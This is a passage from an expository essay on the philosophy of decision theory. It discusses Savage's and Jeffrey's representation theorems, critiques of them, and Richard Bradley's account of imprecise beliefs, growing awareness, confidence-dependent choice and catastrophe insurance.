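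We can make a similar argument against people who violate independence. Let G again be the gamble with a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and a 1/34 chance of nothing. Suppose someone prefers $2,400 to G, but prefers a 34% chance of playing G to a 34% chance of $2,400. If she has the 34% chance of $2,400, she will pay $1 to exchange it for the 34% chance of playing G. If she then learns that she gets to play, she will pay another $1 to exchange G for $2,400. Whatever happens, she ends up $1 or $2 worse off than if she had kept her original chance of $2,400. But she too can avoid the loss by looking ahead, or by making a plan and keeping to it.

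Completeness is harder to defend this way. The argument assumes that an agent will trade what she has for anything she finds at least as good. If she has no view about which of two tickets is better, she can keep the one she has. And no series of trades could show that she ought to rank infinitely many acts that nobody will ever offer her.

### Preferences as choices and as judgements

The rational requirements on preferences also depend on what preferences are. Savage took a preference for *f* over *g* to mean that the agent would choose *f* if she had to choose between them. On this reading, completeness is easy to satisfy, because she has to choose something. We can also apply the theory to animals, machines and groups without knowing much about their psychology. But it becomes hard to explain why choices ought to be transitive, and many people's choices aren't.

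If a preference is instead a judgement that one thing is better than another, transitivity makes sense as a rule of consistency. But nobody has to have a judgement about every pair of options, so this reading doesn't support completeness, and neither reading supports all the axioms.

Bradley, who combines the two readings, notes that a mistake or a strong emotion can stop a disposition to choose from showing itself, just as something soluble won't dissolve in frozen water. He adds that we can't learn from choices alone what an agent thinks her options are. We can see her take the bus, but not what she expects to happen if the traffic is heavy. If we have to ask her that, we might as well ask her what she prefers.

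### Being representable as a maximiser

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, a draft of *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), object that even if we grant all the axioms, an agent we can represent as maximising expected utility may not really be doing so. Similarly, a cash machine isn't a human bank teller, even though we can represent it as one who never gets tired. Or suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and we replace his beliefs and desires with Moriarty's but leave his preferences unchanged. The theorem will still assign him his old beliefs and desires.

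Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, gave a numerical example. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, and an act is worth 10 to her if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Now replace each probability P with b = 9P + 1, so that rain gets 3.7 and no rain gets 7.3. These numbers don't obey the laws of probability. A certain event gets 10 and an impossible one gets 1, while rain and no rain add up to 11. But we can adjust the rule for valuing acts to match, by multiplying each utility by b and then subtracting the utility:

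(3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × 2 − 2) = 27 + 12.6 = 39.6

This is nine times 4.4. Since the new rule multiplies the value of every act by nine, it leaves the agent's ranking unchanged.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that P and b are only different ways of writing down the same beliefs. We could measure length on a scale where we multiply the numbers for two rods, instead of adding them, to find their combined length. Physics would still work if we rewrote its laws to fit. Similarly, b has its own addition law, in which we add the numbers for two incompatible events and subtract 1. For rain and no rain, this gives 3.7 + 7.3 − 1 = 10, the number for an event that is certain.

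This is a good answer to Zynda's example, but the same paper describes other cases where the difference seems real. For instance, suppose the agent's degree of belief in each event is the square root of P, which is about 0.55 for rain and 0.84 for no rain, and she has one of Buchak's risk functions, r(p) = p². Squaring cancels the square root, so the act is worth 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 again. She ranks every act as before, so her preferences obey all of Savage's axioms if the original ones did. But her degrees of belief in rain and no rain add up to more than 1, and she has an attitude to risk that the original description doesn't include.

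David Christensen tried to rule out such agents by adding the norm that someone who thinks one event more probable than another ought to prefer to stake a prize on the more probable one. Meacham and Weisberg reply that any numbers that put the events in the same order satisfy this norm, as the square roots do. Zynda suggested that only the order is real. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because we could no longer say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. They add that the rules for such an ordering, such as that tautologies are more likely than contradictions, are more obvious than the preference axioms that are supposed to justify them.

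### Is the missing link empty or unsupported?

Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for defenders of the argument's third line. If we treat the line as a psychological claim about people whose preferences obey every axiom, we have no evidence about such people, because real people don't obey every axiom. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, and experiments have found reliable violations of both transitivity and independence.

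Alternatively, we could define someone's degrees of belief and utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns to her. Then anyone who has them maximises expected utility by definition, and there is no point in telling her that she ought to. Concluding only that she should act *as if* she maximised expected utility doesn't help, because we already assumed this when we required her to obey the axioms.

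Meacham and Weisberg also suspect a mistake in logic. A driver ought to wear a seat belt, and he will drive faster if he does, but it doesn't follow that he ought to drive faster. Likewise, even if an agent ought to obey the axioms, and would have probabilistic beliefs if she did, it doesn't follow that she ought to have those beliefs. The inference would be safer if nobody could obey the axioms without having such beliefs, but the agent with the square roots seems to do so.

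A defender can reply that expected utility is the best explanation of preferences that obey the axioms. In the square-root case, the agent's attitude to risk has to cancel the distortion in her beliefs exactly, and it is simpler to suppose that there is no distortion. Bradley allows us to choose between representations by asking which is simpler, which fits better with other theories, or which has more plausible implications for the agent's attitudes.

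This reply is convincing for an imaginary agent when all we know about her is that she obeys the axioms. It is less convincing for real people, since rival theories predict their choices better, according to Meacham and Weisberg. It also concerns what someone believes, not what she ought to believe. If we learned that an agent had the square-root beliefs and the matching attitude to risk, her preferences would give us no grounds for criticising her.

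Meacham and Weisberg would rather defend expected utility as we defend ethical claims, by weighing its advantages and disadvantages and comparing its advice with our judgements about cases. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, wants to reverse the order of the argument. It would start with Joyce's defence of probabilistic beliefs, which appeals to their closeness to the truth and not to preferences, and then use those probabilities to justify ranking acts by expected utility. That would explain why preferences ought to obey the axioms. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, objects even to using the standard theorems to measure beliefs, because they assume that the agent already maximises expected utility.

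Bradley agrees that a theorem won't persuade someone who rejects the whole picture of how beliefs and desires produce preferences. He values the theorems because they break a numerical theory down into simple principles. We can compare each principle with our judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less credible. On this view, someone who still endorses Allais's choices after considering the sure-thing principle has a reason to doubt the principle, and the theorem doesn't settle whether they should revise the principle or their judgement about the choices.

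### From preference to choice

Bradley divides the advice to maximise expected utility into two principles:

- **The Rationality Hypothesis:** an agent should prefer one prospect to another exactly when she would expect more benefit if the first were true than if the second were, judging by her own degrees of belief and desire.
- **The Choice Principle:** she should choose whichever available option she most prefers.

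Both theories require only consistency. Someone who drinks vinegar because she thinks it is wine gets a bad result, but she isn't irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains unless they will happen on a Tuesday, and calls the man's preferences irrational. Bradley thinks they are irrational only if the man accepts that pain matters as much on Tuesdays as on other days.

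Broome objects that consistency would then rule out nothing. Our traveller could defend her circular preferences by saying that going to Amsterdam instead of Cardiff is a different outcome from going to Amsterdam instead of Bangkok. So Broome wants principles of rationality to determine which outcomes count as different. Bradley replies that the traveller's own values can determine this. If she doesn't care which ticket she turned down, she can't use this defence.

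Thoma (2021) rejects the Choice Principle because there are also norms for how to frame a decision. Suppose a commuter believes that there may well be a bus strike, but forgets to take it into account when she compares the bus with walking. She prefers the bus and takes it. She has followed the Choice Principle, but she has ignored something she considers relevant. Thoma concludes that preferences are not the only attitudes that rationally constrain choice.

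Bradley accepts that rationality requires an agent to include any contingency she thinks is more than marginally relevant. But he says he never claimed that only preferences constrain choice. The Choice Principle tells an agent what to do once she has a set of options and has ranked them, so we should add an account of framing to it instead of giving it up.

Thoma suggests that such an account would need attitudes to properties, such as the sweetness of fruit. Bradley thinks his theory can already express these as attitudes to propositions. Someone who likes sweet pears but dislikes discoloured ones can consider the proposition that a pear is both sweet and discoloured. If she then most prefers an option that isn't best by her own beliefs and tastes, the fault is in her preferences, not in the rule that she should follow them.

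This is a good defence of the Choice Principle, but the argument based on the theorems still fails. The axioms apply to the options as the agent has described them, so the commuter could obey every axiom and maximise expected utility in the table she drew up, and still be irrational for leaving the strike out of it.

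## What does Bradley add for agents with limited awareness and imprecise opinions?

People overlook things, as the commuter did with the bus strike, and on many questions they have no settled opinion. Bradley thinks the standard theory is essentially right for someone in "opinionated equilibrium", who has reached a judgement on everything relevant to her decision and has made those judgements consistent. For anyone else, he says, the theory is inapplicable rather than false.

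In *Imprecise Bayesianism* (2017), a chapter of his book, Bradley lists four idealisations to relax. The standard agent has consistent attitudes, believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs, is aware of every relevant option, state and outcome, and has a definite opinion about all of them. Behavioural economists relax these assumptions to describe how people really think. Bradley's aim is normative, since he wants to know what full rationality requires of someone with limited time, knowledge and imagination.

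### Choosing what to think about

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella will probably choose badly if she ignores the weather, but she will never finish deciding if she tries to consider every feature of the world. Bradley thinks a useful description of her problem picks out features that could change her decision and that she can judge. She can leave out a dust storm on Mars because it could not change her decision. Rain could change it, but including rain helps little if she has no idea how likely it is.

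A useful description for one person may therefore be useless for another. Bradley concludes that a decision theory should be tolerant, meaning that it should apply however the agent finds it helpful to frame the problem. Savage's theory does badly by this standard because its demands on states and outcomes are hard to meet all at once, as the health insurance example showed. Jeffrey's agent can work with a rougher description, as long as she can judge how probable the outcomes are if she performs the act, but tolerance doesn't help her notice what she has left out.

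### Different things to be unsure about

An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella may be unsure whether it will rain. This is factual uncertainty, the only kind most decision theorists discuss. She may also be unsure whether the umbrella would keep her dry, because it may have holes or the wind may turn it inside out. Bradley calls this option uncertainty. Savage would add the wind and the umbrella's condition to the states. Bradley doubts that this always works, because some processes may be random and nobody can list every condition that would guarantee a dry walk. The agent can still judge that taking the umbrella would give her a 90% chance of staying dry, and Jeffrey's theory lets her use that figure directly.

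Evaluative uncertainty is uncertainty about how good the outcomes are. Someone may know all the specifications of a Porsche and a Ferrari and still not know whether speed matters more than comfort. Bradley objects to the view that values are just preferences, which implies that she could settle this by finding out what she already prefers. He argues that someone choosing between the violin and fencing isn't discovering her tastes, because whichever she takes up will help to form them. He leaves open whether evaluative uncertainty is about facts of value or is some other state of mind, but either way the agent should be able to revise her desirabilities.

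Modal uncertainty is uncertainty about what is possible. A businessman considering an investment can't list technologies that nobody has invented. He can add a state called "anything I haven't thought of", but he has no basis for giving it a probability and no idea what his investment would return in it. Bradley considers this the hardest challenge for the standard theory, since the best choice given the possibilities an agent knows about could turn out to be disastrous.

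Uncertainty also varies in severity. If you don't know when a friend will arrive because you haven't checked the traffic, you can still assign reasonable probabilities to various times, but you have nothing to base them on if you don't know whether she has left or even intends to come.

### Opinions with gaps

Bradley lets an agent leave gaps in her preferences, provided that she could fill them without contradicting the preferences she has. Jeffrey used this condition to defend completeness, and Bradley makes it the theory's basic requirement. Some agents fail to meet it. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, Amsterdam to Delhi, and Delhi to Cardiff, but has never compared Cardiff with Amsterdam. If she ranks Cardiff higher, her preferences among Cardiff, Amsterdam and Delhi form a circle. If she ranks Amsterdam higher, her preferences among Amsterdam, Cardiff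 and Bangkok do. Ranking them equally also contradicts her existing preferences, so she has to give up one of those.

Each acceptable way of filling the gaps gives a complete ranking, which we can describe with a probability function and a desirability function. So Bradley represents the agent by a set of pairs of these functions, as he did earlier in *Revising incomplete attitudes*. The agent prefers one prospect to another if every pair ranks it higher, and has no view if the pairs rank them differently. In his 2020 review of Bradley's book, William Peden points out that this distinguishes two states of mind that a single number would not. Someone who is confident that heads and tails are equally likely has a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads, while someone who doesn't know what to think might have a range from 0.2 to 0.8.

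In Jeffrey's framework, a single complete ranking can fit many pairs of probability and desirability functions, as the job applicant's did, even if the agent is quite sure of her probabilities. So before we treat a range of probabilities as a sign of indecision, we have to determine the probabilities for each complete ranking, using Joyce's confidence ranking or Bradley's conditionals.

Sets of pairs let Bradley describe more ways of changing one's mind. In *Changing Your Mind* (2017), he distinguishes revising an opinion from forming one, withdrawing one, and extending one's opinions to new prospects. Take a homeowner whose probabilities for a flood next year run from 0.05 to 0.15. If she decides on reflection that anything above 0.1 is too high, she forms an opinion by discarding the pairs with higher probabilities. If two surveyors then contradict each other, she may withdraw that opinion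 by putting the pairs back.

If she learns something new, she revises each probability by Bayes' rule. Suppose a forecast of a wet winter is twice as likely if a flood is coming as if one isn't. After she hears this forecast, 0.05 becomes 0.1/1.05, or about 0.095, and 0.15 becomes 0.3/1.15, or about 0.26, so her range is both higher and wider than before.

### Hearing of a third horse

Becoming aware of a new possibility is different, because the agent has no existing probability for it. In Bradley's example, you have studied Speedy and Steady, the only horses you think are in a race, when you hear of a third horse that you know nothing about. Bradley requires your new opinions to cover the third horse, to be consistent, and to differ from your old ones only where you have a reason to change. Hearing of another horse usually gives you no reason to change how you compare Speedy with Steady,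 so the ratio of their probabilities of winning should stay the same. If these were 0.6 and 0.4, and you give the new horse 0.1, they become 0.54 and 0.36. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar rule, called reverse Bayesianism.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani showed that this rule can contradict itself. To adapt one of her examples, suppose you hear someone downstairs and think it is either your landlord, with probability 0.6, or another tenant, with probability 0.4. Then you realise that it could be somebody else. The rule requires the probabilities of the landlord and the tenant to keep their ratio of 3 to 2. But until now you treated "the tenant" and "not the landlord" as the same possibility, so the rule also requires the landlord and "not the landlord" to keep that ratio. Both ratios can stay the same only if "somebody else" has probability 0.

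Bradley accepts the objection and favours a solution by Joe Roussos. You first decide which of your new propositions corresponds to the old one. If it is "the tenant", and you give somebody else a probability of 0.1, the landlord's probability falls to 0.54. If it is "not the landlord", the landlord's probability stays at 0.6 and you divide the remaining 0.4 between the tenant and somebody else. This removes the contradiction, but Bradley admits that we still need an account of how to choose the corresponding proposition.

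Mahtani's own solution is that you had an opinion about the new possibility all along. If a degree of belief is a disposition to bet, you can have a degree of belief about something you have never considered. Bradley replies with a case in which he has never heard of quetzals, but is disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". It would be absurd to conclude that he is 50% confident that quetzals can fly, or that he should be once he hears of them. This is a good reply to the betting account, though Mahtani could define degrees of belief by a different disposition.

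Her request for a clearer account of unawareness is more convincing. In many supposed examples, people know of a possibility but aren't thinking about it. Bradley now separates these cases. He may have a belief about the milk in his fridge without attending to it, and he could easily form an opinion about whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in theirs. Neither counts as strict unawareness, unlike an ancient Egyptian's unawareness of smartphones.

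### Should the homeowner insure?

Suppose a flood would reduce the homeowner's utility by 100, and buying insurance against the whole loss would reduce it by 10. Going uninsured is worth −5 if the probability of a flood is 0.05 and −15 if it is 0.15. She should insure if the probability is above 0.1, but her range includes probabilities on both sides. If she also isn't sure whether to value the loss at 100 or 120, going uninsured could be worth anything from −5 to −18. Insuring is better on some of her probability–utility pairs and worse on others, so she has no preference, but she still has to choose.

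She could apply a rule to the whole range, such as choosing the option with the best worst-case expectation. Or she could make up her mind for the time being, by adopting one probability for this decision without committing herself to it afterwards. There are several ways of doing either, and they give different advice even if we keep the loss at 100:

| Rule | Probability used | Value of going uninsured | Advice |
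|---|---|---|---|
| Worst expectation | 0.15 | −15 | Insure |
| Maximum entropy (the probability nearest to 1/2) | 0.15 | −15 | Insure |
| Average of the two ends | 0.10 | −10 | Either |
| Geometric average of the odds at the two ends | 0.088 | −8.8 | Don't insure |

Now suppose she also has a narrower range, from 0.06 to 0.09, in which she is less confident. On this range, going uninsured is worth between −9 and −6. She should now decline insurance under the worst-expectation rule and all the others, because every probability in the range is below 0.1, so in this example her choice of range matters more than her choice of rule.

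Seamus Bradley finds it odd that Richard Bradley allows gaps in preferences and then spends most of his time on decision rules that fill them. Seamus Bradley would prefer a rule that excludes obviously bad options and leaves the rest open. Such a rule would exclude a policy with the same cover for 20, because that policy is worse than both of the homeowner's other options on every pair. She would still have to pick one of those two, but anyone choosing between equally good options has to do the same.

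The worst-expectation rule recommends Ellsberg's choices, which no expected utility ranking of the money prizes can match. If an agent came to prefer whatever the rule recommended, she might no longer be able to complete her preferences coherently, as Bradley requires. So it seems better to treat the rule as a way of choosing when she has no preference.

The philosopher Katie Steele raises a different objection, which concerns adopting a probability temporarily. Suppose the homeowner uses the average of the two ends of her range, 0.1, as her working probability and then hears the forecast of a wet winter. Revising that probability gives 0.2/1.1, or about 0.182, but revising the whole range and averaging the new ends gives about 0.178.

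A dealer could take advantage of this difference. Before the forecast, he sells her, for 18.10, a bet that pays 100 if there is a flood. The sale is void unless the forecast is wet. If it is wet, he buys the bet back for 17.90. With a small side bet on the forecast, he can make sure she loses money whatever the forecast is.

Bradley sees three possible replies. The agent could average the odds geometrically, which gives about 0.162 whether she revises before or after averaging. She could treat immunity to sure loss as one consideration among others, since anyone whose preferences change over time is open to exploitation. Or she could keep one working probability for the whole problem and revise it as she learns. The last reply best fits the reason for adopting a probability temporarily, which was to make one decision, but it requires her to know where one decision ends and the next begins.

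### Confidence and stakes

We still need to know which range the homeowner should use. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the more important a decision is, the more confident an agent must be in an opinion before she relies on it. Hill represents her opinions by nested sets of probability functions. Wider sets represent vaguer opinions, in which she can be more confident. Her "cautiousness coefficient" is a function that assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes.

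Suppose the homeowner's figures are in pounds, and she is insuring a garden shed. She may rely on the range from 0.06 to 0.09, and so not insure. If the figures are in thousands of pounds and she is insuring her house, she may want the wider range, and so insure. With a fixed range, and utility proportional to money, she would make the same choice both times under the worst-expectation rule. Her choices could also be explained by large losses hurting her disproportionately, but that would be a reason to insure the house even if long records put the probability of a flood at exactly 0.09. On Hill's theory, the higher stakes would make no difference in that case, because she would be fully confident in the exact figure.

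Hill's example is a regional governor who approves a factory because experts put the chance of its fumes reaching nearby crops at no more than 1 in 100,000. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the site. The pollen is exactly as likely to reach the fields, but the possible benefits and harms are a thousand times greater. The governor is not sure enough of the estimate to rely on it with these higher stakes. An expected utility maximiser who kept the same estimate would have to approve both projects.

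Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that the usual argument that such an agent is open to a set of bets that is sure to lose rests on two questionable assumptions. These are that she has a single price at which she would either buy or sell a bet, and that she accepts the same odds whatever the stakes. When a lot is at stake, the homeowner might pay at most 5% of the prize for a bet on a flood and sell one for no less than 15%, while for small stakes those figures might be 6% and 9%. Neither pattern exposes her to a sure loss from a single set of bets.

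Series of choices are harder for these agents, because they have to give up either the sure-thing principle or completeness. An agent who uses the worst-expectation rule gives up the sure-thing principle. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), Hill develops an account that gives up completeness instead, in which an agent lacks a preference exactly when she isn't confident enough for the stakes.

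Confidence also helps with a problem about learning, which Peden discusses. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias sees it land heads 50 times and tails 50 times. Her range of probabilities for heads on the next toss should narrow towards 0.5. But if her set includes every possible starting opinion, however resistant to evidence, the range hardly narrows. One of these opinions might carry as much weight as 9,900 earlier heads, and it would now give heads a probability of (9,900 + 50)/(9,900 + 100) = 0.995. An equally resistant opinion in favour of tails would give heads a probability of 0.005.

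Bradley's answer is to let the agent's range depend on how much confidence she requires. If she needs less, she can ignore the opinions that change least in response to evidence. For example, if she keeps only those that carry no more weight than ten earlier tosses, her range after the 100 tosses runs from 50/110 to 60/110, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, builds a similar idea into a rule for learning, in which new information leads an agent to give up only the conditional beliefs she holds with less confidence.

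### Insuring against hurricanes

In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (online 2024, in print 2025), Bradley applies this approach to insurers. Insurers need to know the probability of very large losses, but the disasters that cause them are rare. The standard database of hurricanes on the Atlantic coast of the United States contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major. There are also many rival models, and firms often average their results. Bradley objects that the models can rest on very different assumptions, and that there have been too few storms to show which models deserve more weight.

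Instead, he would have an insurer choose an acceptable probability of ruin and decide how confident it must be that the true probability is no higher. The insurer would then find the smallest set of projections that gives it that confidence, and hold enough capital to keep the probability of ruin acceptable on every projection in the set. In Bradley's illustration, an insurer that accepts a 0.2% probability of ruin and considers three projections needs about $10 million. A reinsurer that relies on only one of them needs $8 million, so it can take over part of the risk more cheaply.

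The same method affects prices. Suppose an insurer's best estimates of the losses are the same for hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Pakistan, but its evidence about the hurricanes is better. The insurer should then charge more for earthquake cover, unless the benefit of spreading its risks outweighs the weaker evidence.

*Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, also uses hurricane insurance to show how the approach works with several models. LSE's *Managing severe uncertainty* quotes staff at the insurer AXA XL as saying they were assessing ways to implement some of Bradley and Frigg's recommendations. This is evidence that insurers find the approach usable, but not yet that it leads to better decisions.

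Climate policy is another natural application, because climate scientists already report their confidence separately from their probabilities. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) cites estimates of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Scientists have high confidence that this warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

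### Does the theory ask too little?

Peden thinks Bradley makes decision theory more realistic but less useful. The theory allows a huge variety of opinions on almost any evidence, and lets the agent make them as precise as she likes. Yet in arguing for the usual rule of learning, Bradley seems to assume that she shouldn't change her conditional probabilities without a reason. Peden asks why she may then make her opinions more precise without a reason.

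One answer is that an agent who fills a gap in her opinions doesn't overturn anything she already thinks. But Bradley also needs a rule against withdrawing opinions without a reason. Otherwise the agent could replace any opinion in two steps, by dropping it and then filling the gap with a new one.

A stricter theory might include the principle of indifference, which gives each of n possibilities an initial probability of 1/n. Bradley objects that n depends on our choice of language, which is subjective. Peden also rejects the principle as a requirement, but replies that there may be objective reasons to prefer one language to another.

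Bradley's work on insurance partly answers the complaint. He says there that scientists should determine how much confidence each range deserves, based on the amount, quality and diversity of the evidence, and that the decision maker chooses only how much confidence to require. This makes the ranges less arbitrary, at least where there is relevant science. But it gives the homeowner little help in deciding how much confidence to require, beyond suggesting that she should require more for her house than for her shed.

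### What could be added to Savage's theory?

Both confidence and sets of probabilities can be represented without Jeffrey's framework. Hill's agent ranks acts that assign a lottery to each state, much as Savage's agent ranks acts that assign outcomes, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler also used acts when they axiomatised the worst-expectation rule. In one way, imprecise opinions are easier to represent in Savage's theory. If each outcome is equally good in every state, each complete ranking gives a single probability function, while in Jeffrey's theory it may give many. But if an agent had to be able to fill every gap in a ranking of Savage's acts, they would need to be able to rank even the impossible ones.

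Karni and Vierø's version of reverse Bayesianism works without Jeffrey's theory. But new possibilities are more awkward for Savage's theory than for Jeffrey's. If the cook thinks of one more outcome, Savage's rectangular field assumption requires acts that yield it in every state, including states where it is impossible. Jeffrey's agent also has new propositions to rank, but none of them are contradictions.

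Evaluative uncertainty is harder to classify. We could give Savage's agent a set of utility functions to represent her doubts about how much speed matters in a car. But Savage wants outcomes to specify everything she cares about, so any doubts about the car itself have to be represented as uncertainty about the state. Jeffrey's desirabilities can reflect both kinds of doubt, and they change as she learns more about the car.

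Of Bradley's additions, the tolerance of different framings and the direct treatment of option uncertainty rely most on Jeffrey. Someone who isn't sure that her umbrella will keep her dry can enter into Jeffrey's formula a 90% probability that it will. To use Savage's formula, she first has to divide the states finely enough that each one determines whether she gets wet.
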